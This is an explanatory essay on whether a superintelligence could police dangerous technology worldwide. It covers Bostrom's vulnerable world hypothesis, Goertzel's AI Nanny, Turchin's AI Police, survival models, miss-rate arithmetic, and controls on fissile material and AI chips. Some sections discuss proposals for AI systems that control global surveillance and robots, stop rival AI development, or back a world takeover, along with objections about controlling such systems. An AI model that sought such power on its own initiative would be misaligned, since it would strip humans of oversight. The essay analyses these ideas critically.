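# What a superintelligence would need in order to prevent catastrophic technology worldwide

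## What preventive policing of dangerous technology is, and who has proposed it

Preventive policing means finding and stopping a forbidden act before anyone carries it out, rather than punishing it afterwards. Ordinary police forces do some of this, such as breaking up bomb plots, but they rely mostly on deterrence and on arrests after the fact, and every country has murders that its police fail to prevent. Several writers on the long-term future have argued that this approach works only while individuals and small groups cannot do damage on the scale of a civilisation. If technology gave them that power, the police would have to stop very nearly every attempt. Some of these writers have proposed giving the work to an advanced AI. In the strongest version of the proposal, this would be a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task.

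The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the fullest account of the danger in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Michael Nielsen credits many earlier authors with the idea in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), but knows of no in-depth analysis before Bostrom's.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (partly harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck, and it cannot undo an invention.

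Bostrom's main illustration is a counterfactual he calls "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had needed only a piece of metal, some glass and a battery. To persuade his colleagues to keep quiet, Szilard would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. A government could have banned physics research, but the banned physicists would have tried to work out the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery independently. Confiscating the ingredients would have meant taking glass and batteries from everyone. In the better of Bostrom's two endings, people abandon the cities and live without electricity under informers and police raids. In the worse one,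 factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left who can assemble a bomb.

This is more plausible than it sounds. Nielsen calculates that a one-kilotonne explosion releases a little over 4 trillion joules, about $50,000 worth of electricity at wholesale prices. The energy itself is cheap, and before anyone had worked out the physics, there was no obvious reason why releasing it should take an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

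Bostrom generalises from the example. If technology keeps developing, he proposes, it will at some point yield capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough away from what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make a forbidden act virtually impossible, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes it.
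- No dependable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, above all where countries see their vital security interests at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few belong to the "apocalyptic residual", Bostrom's name for those who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. He chose a threshold short of extinction because he thinks even people who distrust surveillance would accept a good deal of it to avoid losses of that size. A death toll of 15 per cent would be more than double the share of the population killed by both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent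 or less.

Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, but says nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false. Nielsen calls the rival view the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that it is extremely unlikely that any set of capabilities will make the end of civilisation near-inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are. He says he implicitly believed this for most of his life and has begun to doubt it. Humanity's survival so far is weaker evidence for the friendly view than it seems. Natural processes combine matter more or less at random and have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, whereas a person who understands the underlying science can go straight to the dangerous ones. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains under a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would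 never have seen a fire and would have every reason to think fire impossible, until their chemists learned enough to start one that consumed everything in its path.

### Why the argument leads to policing

Preventive policing addresses only some of the dangers Bostrom describes. It matters for what he calls Type-1 vulnerabilities, where destruction has become so easy that the apocalyptic residual will bring it about. Some of his other scenarios involve states with strong incentives to strike first, billions of people each doing a little harm, or an experiment that goes wrong. Watching individuals more closely does little to prevent a nuclear first strike, for example.

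How easy a weapon can be to make before the world counts as vulnerable depends on how much damage one weapon does. Bostrom compares two cases in which a team of five semi-skilled people works for a year. If the team produces one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, most cities would probably escape, and the world might not count as vulnerable. If it produces a biological agent that can kill billions after a single release, he expects civilisation to last only a few years under present conditions.

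He considers gentler remedies for Type-1 cases and finds each of them partial. Secrecy works only until someone rediscovers the secret. Deterrence doesn't work on people who accept their own destruction. Screening people or persuading them out of destructive motives also has limited effect, and he roughly estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. This is because nobody knows how many willing people a future technology would require. It might take hundreds, each destroying one city, or it might take one. If the critical number could lie anywhere across three to six powers of ten, with each power equally likely, then halving the residual, a shift of 0.3 of a power of ten, would prevent catastrophe in only 5 to 10 per cent of cases.

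Restricting materials deserves more credit than Bostrom's easy-nukes story suggests. It fails in the story because he chose glass, metal and batteries as the ingredients. Actual nuclear weapons need a rare material, and control over that material has helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states at nine. Bostrom accepts the point for biology too, where he suggests that a small number of closely monitored providers could sell DNA synthesis as a service, so that customers would not need their own machines. His case for watching everybody therefore weakens as a technology's ingredients get scarcer.

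He concludes that, for the hard cases, states would have to be able to intercept anyone who begins preparing an act of mass destruction. They would also need some form of global governance to get every state to take part, because a pandemic that started in a single country without such a system would spread to others.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates preventive policing with a hypothetical system he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones facing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and software classifies the wearer's activity in real time from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. If the software detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a human "freedom officer" at a monitoring station. The officer can speak to the wearer through the tag to ask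 for an explanation or a better view. If the officer is still suspicious, they can send an inspector, a police rapid response unit or a drone. A wearer who continues after repeated warnings faces arrest or some other penalty.

In the sketch, citizens may take the tag off only in places with adequate sensors of their own, including most indoor spaces and motor vehicles. To protect privacy, software blurs intimate body parts and can withhold faces and names until they are needed for an investigation. AI systems and human supervisors monitor the officers for abuse.

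Bostrom says that he chose the tag's Orwellian name on purpose and that the details are "for illustration only". In one variant he mentions, the software could send an anonymised feed to 100 random citizens and alert the authorities only if at least ten thought it warranted a closer look. In another, only people on a long list "of heightened concern" might have to wear tags, which would be far less intrusive but would miss anyone the list-makers had not thought of. He gives around $140 per person per year as an example of a price at which the whole scheme would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

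Bostrom argues that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives one reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, but he explicitly declines to judge whether it outweighs the reasons against. Among those he lists are the risks that despots could become safe from rebellion, that people could grow guarded and conventional because everything is recorded, and that a bad ideology could capture a world government that nobody could then replace. He also argues that a society that wanted the protection might have to build a surveillance system early and leave it mostly unused, because the system would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might give only days or hours of warning. He grants that having such a system on standby would itself make oppression more likely.

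### Proposals to give the job to an AI

The Panopticon uses AI to sort video, but people still make the decisions. Eight years earlier, in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel had proposed handing much more over to AI. He developed the idea in a journal article, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (2012). The singularity is a runaway growth of machine intelligence with unpredictable results. Goertzel wanted a temporary AI guardian to delay it and keep other dangerous technologies in check while people worked out how to bring it about safely.

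The AI Nanny he describes in the 2011 essay would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems all over the world, online and physical. It would control a large force of robots and have connections to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems of homes and other buildings. It would choose its actions by calculating which of them best served an explicit set of goals, and its makers would build in the following:

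- leave those goals unchanged, and avoid any rapid change in its own intelligence;
- cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years;
- help to abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of common goods such as food, water and housing;
- prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals;
- avoid actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them in advance;
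- stay open to thoughtful people who suggest that it has misread its goals.

Unlike Bostrom's proposal, Goertzel's has a single agent observe, judge and enforce, and it expires after 200 years, a figure Goertzel admits is arbitrary. It also widens the job from stopping destructive acts to stopping the development of whole technologies. Both agree that destruction is getting easier, but they differ on whether humans can keep up. Goertzel assumes that people will become less and less able to monitor technology worldwide, while Bostrom thinks it plausible that a state making full use of the tools available in 2019 could already stabilise a considerable part of the Type-1 range. Neither backs his view with an estimate of what the monitoring would involve.

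Most of the objections Goertzel answers concern trust and control. The best known comes from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. According to the GreaterWrong wiki entry *Nanny AI*, they argued that making a Nanny AI safe would require solving most or all of the problems of making any superintelligence safe. Goertzel finds it implausible that a guardian with fixed goals would be harder to build than an AI that keeps its goals while rewriting itself, but he concedes that the guardian's goals might still go wrong in ways nobody could undo.

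In *Narrow AI Nanny*, an undated paper from about 2018, Alexey Turchin responds to the safety objection by dropping the superintelligence. He considers Goertzel's "mildly superhuman" machine superintelligent and therefore too hard to control. His alternative, which he calls AI Police, is a global surveillance state that runs on narrow AI, meaning systems that do limited tasks well and whose power comes mostly from access to large amounts of data. He thinks an intelligence service of a nuclear superpower is most likely to build it. The builder would first gain a decisive advantage over all rivals and know that it had one, then use that advantage to take over the world. Next it would set up global surveillance of every source of catastrophic risk, including biology, nuclear weapons and unauthorised AI research, and finally it would ban advanced AI or let it develop slowly by a safe path. Turchin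 says he does not recommend this, and he warns that a government that overestimated its advantage could start a world war.

Turchin adds that coverage would have to be complete. His AI Police would do what intelligence agencies do now, except that "there will be no blind spots". He worries in particular that the people who run the system could go unmonitored. In a companion paper, *First human upload as AI Nanny*, the police software acts as the operating system of most computers, so much of the monitoring would happen inside the machines.

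### What intelligence can and cannot supply

Even if the safety problem were solved and a superintelligence shared the aims of the people it protects, its ability to police dangerous technology willingly and successfully would depend on the technology. Bostrom says the feasibility of surveillance and interception depends on how long the technology takes to deploy destructively, how observable the actions involved are, and whether an observer can tell them apart from behaviour that nobody wants to prohibit. He leaves all three questions open because the answers differ between technologies.

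Greater intelligence would help with some of this. It could interpret the same footage better than human officers do, and connect a purchase in one country with a rented room in another. It could plan, for example by stationing drones where trouble is most likely, and design cheaper sensors and faster vehicles. But somebody or something would still have to manufacture and install the sensors. Goertzel himself lists the surveillance network and the robots separately from the intelligence. When asked how the Nanny would notice people building a machine smarter than itself, he compares it to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimpanzees, which assumes that the supervisor is already in the room.

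Distance also limits how quickly a superintelligence could intervene. A signal at the speed of light takes about 0.07 seconds to travel 20,000 kilometres, halfway around the Earth, so the system could detect a threat anywhere on Earth and decide what to do with very little delay. Reaching the threat would take longer, since a drone flying at 200 kilometres an hour needs half an hour to cover 100 kilometres. Better planning can shorten the distance and better engineering can raise the speed, but travel will always take some time. Signals between planets also take minutes to arrive.

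The work therefore consists of a chain of five physical tasks. The system has to restrict access to any scarce materials and machines a dangerous project needs, observe the places where someone could carry on such a project anyway, and recognise the project among similar harmless activity. Then it has to arrive in time and stop the attempt without triggering the harm it came to prevent.

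## How few failures the system could allow

How reliably a system must carry out these five tasks depends on how many attempts it faces and how much damage one successful attempt would do. A planner can roughly estimate both before choosing any sensors or drones.

### A model of how long civilisations last

The most useful model comes from a paper about extraterrestrials. Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, wanted to explain why astronomers have found no other civilisations, and worked out how long one would survive once many of its members could destroy it. His model has two parameters. E is the number of actors (people, groups or states) who control a means of ending civilisation. P is the chance that any one of them uses it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. The actors behave independently, and the first use ends everything. The chance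 that the civilisation still exists after y years is then

(1 − P)^(E × y)

When P is small, the result depends almost entirely on E × P, the expected number of civilisation-ending acts per year. Sotos proves that the average lifetime must be less than 1/(E × P) years. The median lifetime of such civilisations is about 0.7/(E × P) years, and 1 per cent end within a seventieth of that. After 80 median lifetimes, only one in 10^24 is left, roughly one for all the stars in the visible universe.

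E includes only actors who could both make the weapon and deliver it on a sufficient scale. Sotos put E at about 2 in 2018, for the leaders of the United States and Russia. To gauge how far biotechnology might raise E, he counted the people who published scientific papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. He found about 1.56 million names, almost 180,000 of them on five or more papers. He claims only that this is a large pool of people who might be able to use a dangerous technique if somebody discovered one, not that they could end civilisation now.

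If 10,000 people had the capability and each had a one in ten million chance per year of using it, civilisation's median lifetime would be about 700 years, but the risk of catastrophe would reach 1 per cent within ten years. Sotos also imagines a future in which a million hospital staff routinely engineer treatments that could be adapted to cause such a catastrophe. Keeping the ten-year risk to 1 per cent would then require each person's annual chance of doing so to be below one in a billion, which he calls "perhaps an impossibility, given human nature".

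The model's assumption that the weapon never fails is pessimistic, but giving everyone the same P is optimistic, because for any given average, survival is less likely when the risk is concentrated in a few people. In the extreme case, one capable person who is certain to act ends the civilisation at once. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) adapts the formula to unequal actors by counting dangerous people several times, so three people who are each six times as likely to act as everyone else count as eighteen. Sotos accepts that good defences would shrink E, but he doesn't know whether anything short of "pervasive and perfect surveillance" could bring P to zero.

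### The tolerable miss rate

In a reference case, all 8.2 billion people are able to destroy civilisation, one in a million is willing, and each willing person tries on average once in ten years. That makes 8,200 willing people and 820 attempts a year. Averaged over the whole population, P is one in ten million, the same as in Sotos's example with 10,000 people. But E is 8.2 billion, so E × P is 820, and without any policing half of such civilisations would be destroyed within about seven and a half hours.

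At 820 attempts a year, there would be 82,000 over a century. If policing has a probability m of missing each attempt, the chance that it misses none is (1 − m)^82,000. For that chance to be 99 per cent, m can be no more than about 1.2 in 10 million, which is the tolerable miss rate for the reference case. At that rate, one attempt in 8.2 million would get through, or one every 10,000 years. A system that stopped 99.9 per cent of attempts would be far better at its job than any police force in history has been at preventing murder, but it would still let one through about every fifteen months.

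Some people would want a stricter target than 1 per cent. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* discusses a report that the physicist Arthur Compton, during the wartime atomic bomb project, treated about 3 in a million as the highest acceptable risk of global catastrophe. If that limit applied to a century of policing, the system could miss only one attempt in 27 billion.

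The requirement is much looser if a missed attempt destroys a city rather than the world. The table is based on the same 820 attempts a year, and its last row on an assumed million deaths per city destroyed.

| Target | Largest share of attempts the system could miss |
|---|---|
| 99 per cent chance of no miss in a century | 1 in 8.2 million |
| 99 per cent chance of losing no more than ten cities in a century | 1 in 17,000 |
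| One city lost per year on average | 1 in 820 |
| No more than 15 per cent of the world's population killed in a decade | about 1 in 7 |

The last row uses Bostrom's death-toll threshold for the devastation of civilisation. Hardly anyone would call a system successful if it lost 1,230 cities in ten years, but the row shows that the same police force could be adequate against one technology and hopeless against another.

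These looser figures are probably too favorable to the system, because they assume that the number of attempts stays the same after the first city is lost. Bostrom expects such an attack to make the idea familiar everywhere, which would make others more likely to try it.

Survival is also a poor measure when each attack kills only part of the population. Sotos describes an earlier model by Cooper, in which each of 10 billion people has a one in ten million chance per year of releasing a disease that kills about half the population. Cooper found that humanity would last 8,000 years on average before extinction. But those odds imply about 1,000 attacks in the first year. Humanity could last that long only if the population collapsed until too few people were left to attack often.

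### What extra layers buy

No single sensor or patrol seems likely to fail only once in 8 million tries, so a designer would want several layers of protection. If the layers fail independently, their miss rates multiply. Twenty-three layers that each catch half of the attempts reaching them would together miss one in 8.4 million, which just meets the target. Seven layers that each catch 90 per cent, or four that each catch 99 per cent, would also be enough. Three layers at 99 per cent would miss one in a million, which leaves about an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe in a century.

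A layer counts only if it can stop an attempt by itself. Observing a project, recognising it, reaching it and stopping it make up a single layer, because an interception needs all four to work. If each works 99 per cent of the time, the interception works only 96 per cent of the time. Controlling a scarce material is a separate layer, because it can stop a project that nobody has noticed. A second chance to intercept the project later is also a separate layer, provided it uses different sensors and a different patrol.

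Multiplying the layers' miss rates underestimates the risk when the layers share a cause of failure. Suppose that one attempt in 100,000 coincides with something that disables every layer at once, such as a faulty software update or a corrupt official with access to the whole network. The system will then miss at least that share of attempts no matter how many layers it has, and the chance of catastrophe in a century will be at least 56 per cent. If every attempt that reached its point of no return during a worldwide outage succeeded, the system could be down for only about six and a half minutes per century. That figure assumes outages happen at random, but somebody who knew when one was coming could wait for it.

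The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) says that any sound risk analysis includes a systematic account of how events depend on each other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that multiplying the chances of avoiding each kind of catastrophe does not generally give the chance of avoiding them all, because the catastrophes may overlap or share causes.

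Putting a single superintelligence in charge makes shared failures harder to rule out. Its cameras, chemical sensors and purchase records may be physically separate, but one system interprets all of them. If its model of a dangerous project is wrong, such a project can pass every layer that relies on that model. Designers could assign some layers to separately built systems, or use barriers that need no interpretation, such as a vault that opens only with several people's keys. This would lose some of the advantage of having one system connect all the evidence.

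Attempts can also be related to each other. Sotos suggests that a civilisation might face a long series of different destructive technologies, each needing its own defence, much as attackers accumulate unpatched software flaws. An average over 82,000 attempts is therefore a poor guide to how the system would handle the first attempt of a new kind.

### How many people would try

The estimate of 820 attempts a year rests on assumptions that nobody has measured. The one-in-a-million figure comes from Bostrom, who thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. He bases this on the variety of human motives, including revenge, delusion and curiosity, and has no count of such people.

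One objection is that hardly anyone wants a global catastrophe, not even most people who commit political violence. Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, points out that most terrorists have goals that require humanity to survive. The Irish Republican Army, for example, could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by destroying global society. Torres is more worried about people who believe the world must be destroyed to be saved, people who would remove humans to protect the biosphere, and people who want to kill as many others as possible before they die. Strict negative utilitarians, who think ethics is only about minimising suffering, might also conclude that the surest way to do that is to kill everyone.

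A few such groups have existed. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat* reports that RISE, a Chicago group in the 1970s, wanted to destroy humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few environmentally conscious revolutionaries. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, hoping to start an apocalyptic war. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed thirteen people and injured thousands.

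Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, consider it almost certain that among 8 billion people "at least a handful" would decide to exterminate humanity. They rate the likelihood of terrorism actually causing harm on that scale as extremely low in the near to medium term, mainly because the capability is so hard to get. If only five people in the world were willing, rather than the 8,200 in the reference case, and each still tried once in ten years, there would be 50 attempts in a century. The tolerable miss rate would then be about one in 5,000, over a thousand times higher than in the reference case, but the system would still have to stop 99.98 per cent of attempts.

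The small number of past attacks doesn't settle which figure is closer. According to *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, bioterrorism is rare mostly because of technological limits, and many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience, and reports that biological weapons are both hard to make and bad weapons. If attacks have been rare mainly because the weapons are hard to make, the record shows little about a world in which everybody has the means. The record is more reassuring if most violent people have no use for such a weapon.

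People willing to attack might also fail even if the police never intervene. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, use a risk-chain model, in which a would-be attacker must get through a series of steps, any of which can fail. They conclude that powerful actors are the likelier culprits, although there are fewer of them, and that weak actors matter more as the number of steps falls. In a hypothetical six-step project, an actor with a 90 per cent chance of success at each step finishes 53 per cent of the time, while an actor with a 50 per cent chance finishes 1.6 per cent of the time, a 34-fold difference. With two steps, the difference is only about threefold.

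The reference case leaves this out by assuming that everyone is capable and that every attempt will work unless someone stops it. If only 1.6 per cent of the 820 attempts would work when nobody stopped them, the tolerable miss rate rises to about one in 130,000. The same reasoning suggests that counting lone attackers may miss much of the danger. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes a complaint by Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson, who co-wrote the risk-chain paper, that a focus on individual attackers has left threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".

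Kallenborn and Ackerman add that a project that needs several people is much less likely to happen, because in most cases all of them have to share the motive. If each attempt took a team of five, the 8,200 willing people could make at most 164 attempts a year, even if they all found partners. Most would probably fail to find them or give themselves away while looking.

Accidents, however, raise the estimate. Torres imagines 500 people with access to a button that would destroy the world, each with a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing it by mistake. The chance of destruction within a decade would then be 99 per cent. In the reference case, where everyone has the means, an accident rate of one in ten million per person per year would add another 820 events a year, which a system that looked only for hostile intent would miss.

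Reducing the number of willing people, even if that number is uncertain, would seem to be an alternative to watching everybody. Bostrom estimates that halving this residual would remove only 5 or 10 per cent of the risk, but his estimate is for a world without effective policing, where 410 attempts a year would end civilisation almost as surely as 820. Once policing has cut the chance of a miss to 1 per cent per century, halving the number of attempts roughly halves the remaining risk. Bostrom thinks screening could also make a meaningful difference in the first few years of a technology, while only people in a particular kind of laboratory can use it.

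Arrests would help for the same reason. In the reference case, each willing person can keep trying for life. If the police prevented everyone they caught from trying again, new attempts would come only from people not yet caught and from newcomers. With about 130 million births a year and one person in a million willing, a century would bring roughly 20,000 attempts instead of 82,000, and the system could miss one attempt in 2 million.

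The policing might also create some of the people it is meant to stop. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that the apocalyptic residual has no fixed size and that totalitarian rule radicalises a significant part of it. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. He fears a vicious circle in which expanding surveillance drives more people to want destruction, which then seems to justify more surveillance. His evidence comes from the novel and from scholarship on totalitarianism, and he doesn't estimate the size of the effect. The concern still has some weight, because a system that doubled the number of willing people would have to halve its miss rate to keep the risk the same.

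## Controlling materials, machines and chips at the source

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). If the plutonium or highly enriched uranium for a bomb could come only from these sites, a police force could watch them instead of watching 8.2 billion people.

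Restricting supplies comes before sensors and patrols because every restriction that holds leaves fewer people and places to watch. In the reference case, the whole system can miss only one attempt in 8.2 million. If restrictions on a scarce ingredient independently stopped 99 per cent of attempts, the other safeguards could miss one in 82,000 of the rest.

A chokepoint is a material, machine or service that a dangerous project needs and that few suppliers can provide. With few suppliers, a regulator knows whom to inspect. The best chokepoints also have no easy substitute, so a buyer who is refused can't switch, and they come in units that an inspector can count and track from owner to owner. It also helps if the item has little everyday use, because then hardly anyone minds the controls.

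A regulator who finds a chokepoint can do one of four things with it:

- ban the item, which takes it away from every legitimate user as well;
- license the buyers, which costs them time and turns away some who would have done no harm;
- centralise the item as a monitored service, so that customers get the product without owning the machine, at some cost to their privacy and independence;
- let people own the item and track each unit, which interferes least with their work but means that somebody has to go and retrieve it when something looks wrong.

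Leakage figures usually give the share of goods that goes missing, but a planner needs to know whether the missing amount is enough for a project. An inspectorate that tracked 99.9 per cent of 1,000 tonnes of bomb material would still lose a tonne, enough for dozens of bombs. On this measure, nuclear material is easier to control than AI chips, which are easier to control than synthetic DNA.

### Fissile material

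Making fissile material (plutonium or enriched uranium) is the hardest step in building a nuclear weapon, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008). Fissile material is also close to an ideal chokepoint, because almost nobody outside the nuclear industry has any use for it.

Current nuclear rules combine licensing with tracking. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states promise not to supply fissile material, or equipment specially designed to make it, to countries without nuclear weapons unless the IAEA can inspect how the material is used. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries, restricts sales of related technology that a buyer could divert to a weapons programme. The IAEA checks the material at declared sites. Plant operators bear most of the cost because they must keep detailed accounts and let inspectors in.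 The IAEA publishes design guidelines that make new plants cheaper to inspect.

The best-known failure of these rules involved machines and know-how. Uranium is usually enriched in gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the useful form of uranium from the rest. Wood and colleagues describe how the technology spread from the Netherlands to Pakistan and then to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch contractor in the 1970s, took centrifuge designs home and later sold the technology through a network of middlemen and workshops in several countries. The Nuclear Suppliers Group already existed when he made those sales, and the network had operated for well over a decade before it collapsed in 2004.

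Khan's customers saved time by buying from him, but they may not have needed him. R. Scott Kemp, an MIT nuclear scientist and former adviser to the US State Department, argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that better manufacturing tools and wider access to information have probably already put enrichment within reach of developing countries. Drawing partly on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, he concludes that nearly every state could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any material that export controls could cover. He found that 14 countries got centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources" (Nextgov, *Expert*, 2014). He thinks access to the technology stopped being a real constraint in the 1970s and 1980s. According to MIT News, he also found that today's policies would not have stopped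 past programmes.

Enriching uranium for a bomb also takes far fewer people, less space and less electricity than it once did. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes Kemp's description of the wartime plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which employed 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that made enough material for one bomb a year. Such a plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator, and Kemp thought that in 2014 it might cost as little as $20 million.

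If Kemp is right, export controls deserve less credit than they usually get for the small number of nuclear-armed states, and most countries that could have built a bomb either chose not to or gave in to persuasion or pressure. Kemp therefore suggests returning to institutions that focus on states' motives. LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* accepts that the controls are porous, but notes that American nuclear experts have argued about this since 1945 and doubts that one article will settle it.

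But Kemp's remedy does little for preventive policing. A government can weigh the value of a bomb against the loss of trade and allies, but members of the apocalyptic residual don't care about those losses. The main protection against them is the scale of the work. A lone attacker doesn't have the $20 million or the team of technicians it requires, and would still need uranium. The chokepoint therefore seems to work well against individuals, less well against a rich and disciplined organisation, and poorly against states. A superintelligence that wanted to stop all three would have to find hidden buildings the size of a cafeteria, which Kemp considers enormously difficult.

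A superintelligence would also have to keep dangerous technologies from becoming even easier to make, which can mean restricting research as well as trade. Bostrom thinks it would be sensible to discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, because any method that needs less energy or a smaller plant removes a barrier to making bombs. He doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power would make up for this.

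### AI chips

Goertzel's AI Nanny and Turchin's AI Police would both have to stop other people from building a rival AI. The most obvious way is to control the specialised chips that developers use to train large AI systems.

Few companies can make AI chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, and according to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has about 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced processors. Most AI chips probably come from two or three of its plants. Two or three companies dominate the high-speed memory that the chips need, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China is building its own supply chain, but for now inspectors could cover most of the world's production by visiting at most a few dozen sites.

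Controlling chips becomes difficult once they leave the factory. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip, into China. That would be about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's.

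Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated this figure in two ways. For the export side, it added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. For the Chinese side, it multiplied the likely number of sellers by plausible sales per seller. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000, which agree fairly well. However, the first relies on a guess that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

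The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so the number of missing chips is uncertain by more than a factor of five, even after three years of enforcement by the United States, whose companies design them. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024 alone.

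Some clues to chip smuggling were in ordinary business records. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Neither gap proves smuggling. A superintelligence with access to every country's customs data could spot such gaps almost immediately, instead of a year or two later, but it would still need people or robots to go and look for the chips, and authority inside China, where selling them is legal.

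#### Checking where each chip is

A more direct approach is to track the chips themselves. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several ways to do this, including audits at the buyer's site, regular certificates from an American company that controls the chips, and "ping-based" location checks. In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Network delays usually make the estimate less precise.

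Whether chip tracking would work was in dispute for much of 2026. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) also reports that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

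On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for checking which chips a customer has and where they are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 processors. If Epoch AI's 660,000 H100-equivalents are 3 per cent of the world's stock, the total at the end of 2025 was about 22 million. Even if each processor the tool covers is worth two or three H100s, it covers little more than 1 per cent of that total. Its use also shows only that tracking works for customers who agree to run the software.

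The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. By early December 2026 it was close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with two other measures. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines.

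Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March allows "periodic" inspections, which would give a dishonest owner time to hide violations before the inspectors arrive. The bill also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the first requirements. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point about inspections is sound, because a predictable inspection mainly shows that the chips are there on that day.

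Tracking chips can also help honest buyers. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that without location checks, officials must choose between broad restrictions that hurt legitimate customers and generous approvals that help smugglers. If officials could see where each chip was, they could safely approve more sales.

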